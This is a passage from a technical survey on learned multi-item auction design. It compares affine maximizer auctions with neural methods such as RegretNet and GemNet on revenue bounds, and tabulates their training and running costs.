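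The certified bounds also limit how much revenue can be lost by using an AMA. With two bidders and two uniform items, the optimum is at most 0.892, and the best mixed bundling auction with reserve prices, which is an AMA, earns 0.871. Restricting the search to AMAs therefore loses at most 0.021, or 2.4% of the bound. The actual loss could be much smaller, or even zero, because the best AMA may earn more than 0.871 and the optimum may be below 0.892.

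The dual solution suggests some loss. Jiang and colleagues used the virtual values to map who should get each item when the second bidder's values are 0.03 and 0.63. The map has sharp borders like GemNet's, while AMenuNet's allocation is very different. However, quite different allocations can produce similar revenues.

With three bidders and two items, selling each item in a separate Myerson auction is an AMA and earns 1.0625, so the best AMA earns at most 5.1% less than the upper bound on the optimum. Finding an AMA with higher revenue would shrink this gap.

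Okada and Mikami show that if the seller must always sell both items, an AMA is optimal for two bidders with values uniform on $[c, c+1]$, for every $c$. For $c = 0$, it earns $637/810 \approx 0.786$. GemNet earns 0.876, so letting the seller keep items is worth at least 0.09. Any revenue that AMAs lose on $[0,1]$ must therefore come from their rules for when the seller keeps an item and how the threat of keeping it affects prices.

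For $c \ge 91/15$, the loss is zero even when the seller may keep items. At $c = 7$, separate auctions earn 14.667, a second-price auction for the pair earns 14.767, and the optimal AMA earns 14.786. For smaller $c$, including the standard test on $[0,1]$, the unrestricted optimum was still unknown in November 2026.

For the larger auctions in the first table, the only easy upper bound on revenue is the total value of the items to the bidders who value them most. This is 3.33 for two bidders and five items, 4.17 for five bidders and five items, and 7.5 for three bidders and ten items. AMenuNet collects between 68% and 81% of these amounts, but no auction could collect the full amount without knowing the bidders' values, so nobody can yet say how much revenue AMAs lose at these sizes.

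### Training and running costs

Reported times come from different computers and different auctions, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Auction | Training time | Work after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RochetNet | 1 buyer, 2 items | about 10 minutes | none |
| RegretNet | 1 buyer, 2 items | 11 hours | a search for lies, to estimate regret |
| AMenuNet | 5 bidders, 5 items | 1 hour 50 minutes | none |
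| GemNet | 3 bidders, 2 items | 15 minutes to a few hours | price changes (about an hour for 2 bidders) |
| Dual bound | 3 bidders, 2 items | 5 to 10 hours on up to four A100 processors | an exact sum over the grid |

AMenuNet trains on up to 262 million sampled profiles, compared with RegretNet's 640,000, but it calculates scores and payments only once per profile, whereas RegretNet has to search for bidders' misreports.

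Running a finished auction takes little computation by comparison. A lottery AMA for three bidders and ten items has about 60 candidates left after training, and scoring them takes about 1,800 multiplications. A RegretNet of the size described earlier takes about 91,000 multiplications for the same auction. GemNet also has to store its price changes. With two bidders and two items, that can mean storing about a million numbers, one for each paid option in each of the 3,527 menus it adjusted.

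The computation needed for upper bounds grows fastest with the number of items. With 50 levels and two items, a bidder has 2,500 possible value vectors, and the routing table $\Pi$ has 6.25 million entries for every combination of rivals' values. Jiang and colleagues avoid learning each entry separately by giving every sender and every receiver a short vector and computing the entry from the two. But the program still has to solve for the flow through all the value vectors, and there are 125,000 of these with three items and about $10^{17}$ with ten.
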